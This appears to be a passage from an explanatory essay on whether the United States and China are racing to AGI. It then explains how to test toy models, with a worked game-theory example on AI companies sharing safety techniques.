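This evidence is inconclusive because low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money as much as a lack of interest, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The sources are also not fully independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China and the research behind the one in Transformer, and Rendall and colleagues, who reach a similar conclusion, rely partly on his work. Späth disagrees and describes the contest between the United States and China as one in which the first to finish wins. He bases this on the importance of leading models, computing power and talent, which explains why a state might race but is not evidence that China has decided to.

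The United States fits the definition better, though not consistently. Axios reported, based on private conversations with senior Biden officials, that they calculated every move to keep China from reaching AGI first, and the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Trump administration has opposed many AI rules but is less clearly aiming for AGI. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A state racing to AGI would be unlikely to loosen those controls or to force Anthropic to withdraw its best models, as the government did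 in June 2026.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 chapter, concludes that the story of a race to AGI between the United States and China was built and promoted almost entirely by American actors. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he observes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and finds them among companies based mainly in the United States. Those companies say openly that they want AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Models of competing firms therefore describe something that is clearly happening, but the race between two states that other models describe may not have started. Models of that race could still be useful as a warning, because Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so.

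### How to read a toy model

A reader can test any of these models without checking all the mathematics:

1. Write down the result in one sentence.
2. Find the assumption that drives it, by asking what stops each player from doing the opposite.
3. Replace that assumption with a plausible alternative, keep everything else the same and solve the model again.
4. If the result changes, find the value at which it changes and ask what evidence would show which side of it the world is on.

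Suppose that two AI companies have each discovered a different safety technique and must decide whether to share it. Each company has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident, which falls to 4 per cent if it gets the other's technique. A company's payoff falls by 30 if it has an accident, and by 1 if it shares its technique, because it gives up a small commercial edge.

In this model, a company that shares loses 1 without changing its own risk, whatever the other company does. So neither shares, and each expects to lose 3, although each would expect to lose only 2.2 if both shared. A newspaper might report that a mathematical model shows AI companies will never share safety research voluntarily.

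What stops a company from sharing is that it gains nothing when its rival is safer. This follows from the assumption that an accident hurts only the company that has it. The reverse is plausible, because a serious accident could lead governments and customers to turn against the whole industry. Suppose, then, that an accident at either company costs both of them 30:

| A company's expected loss when | An accident hurts one company | An accident hurts both |
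|---|---|---|
| neither shares | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| it shares alone | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| only its rival shares | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| both share | 2.2 | 3.4 |

In the right-hand column, a company does better by sharing, whether or not its rival does, so the result has reversed. Other assumptions matter much less. For example, if each company's risk were 20 per cent and fell to 14, accidents would be more common, but the decision about whether to share would not change in either column.

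The last step is to find how much of the cost of a rival's accident a company must bear before sharing is worthwhile. Sharing cuts the rival's risk by six percentage points, which is worth 1.8 to a company that bears the full cost. Since sharing costs 1, it is worthwhile only if the company bears more than about 56 per cent. The newspaper's "never" should therefore be "not if a company bears less than about 56 per cent of the cost of a rival's accident". This threshold depends on the cost of sharing, and at a cost of 2 neither company would share in either column. To apply the model to real companies, a researcher would have to find out what sharing costs them and how much they lose in sales, investment and freedom from regulation when a competitor has an accident.
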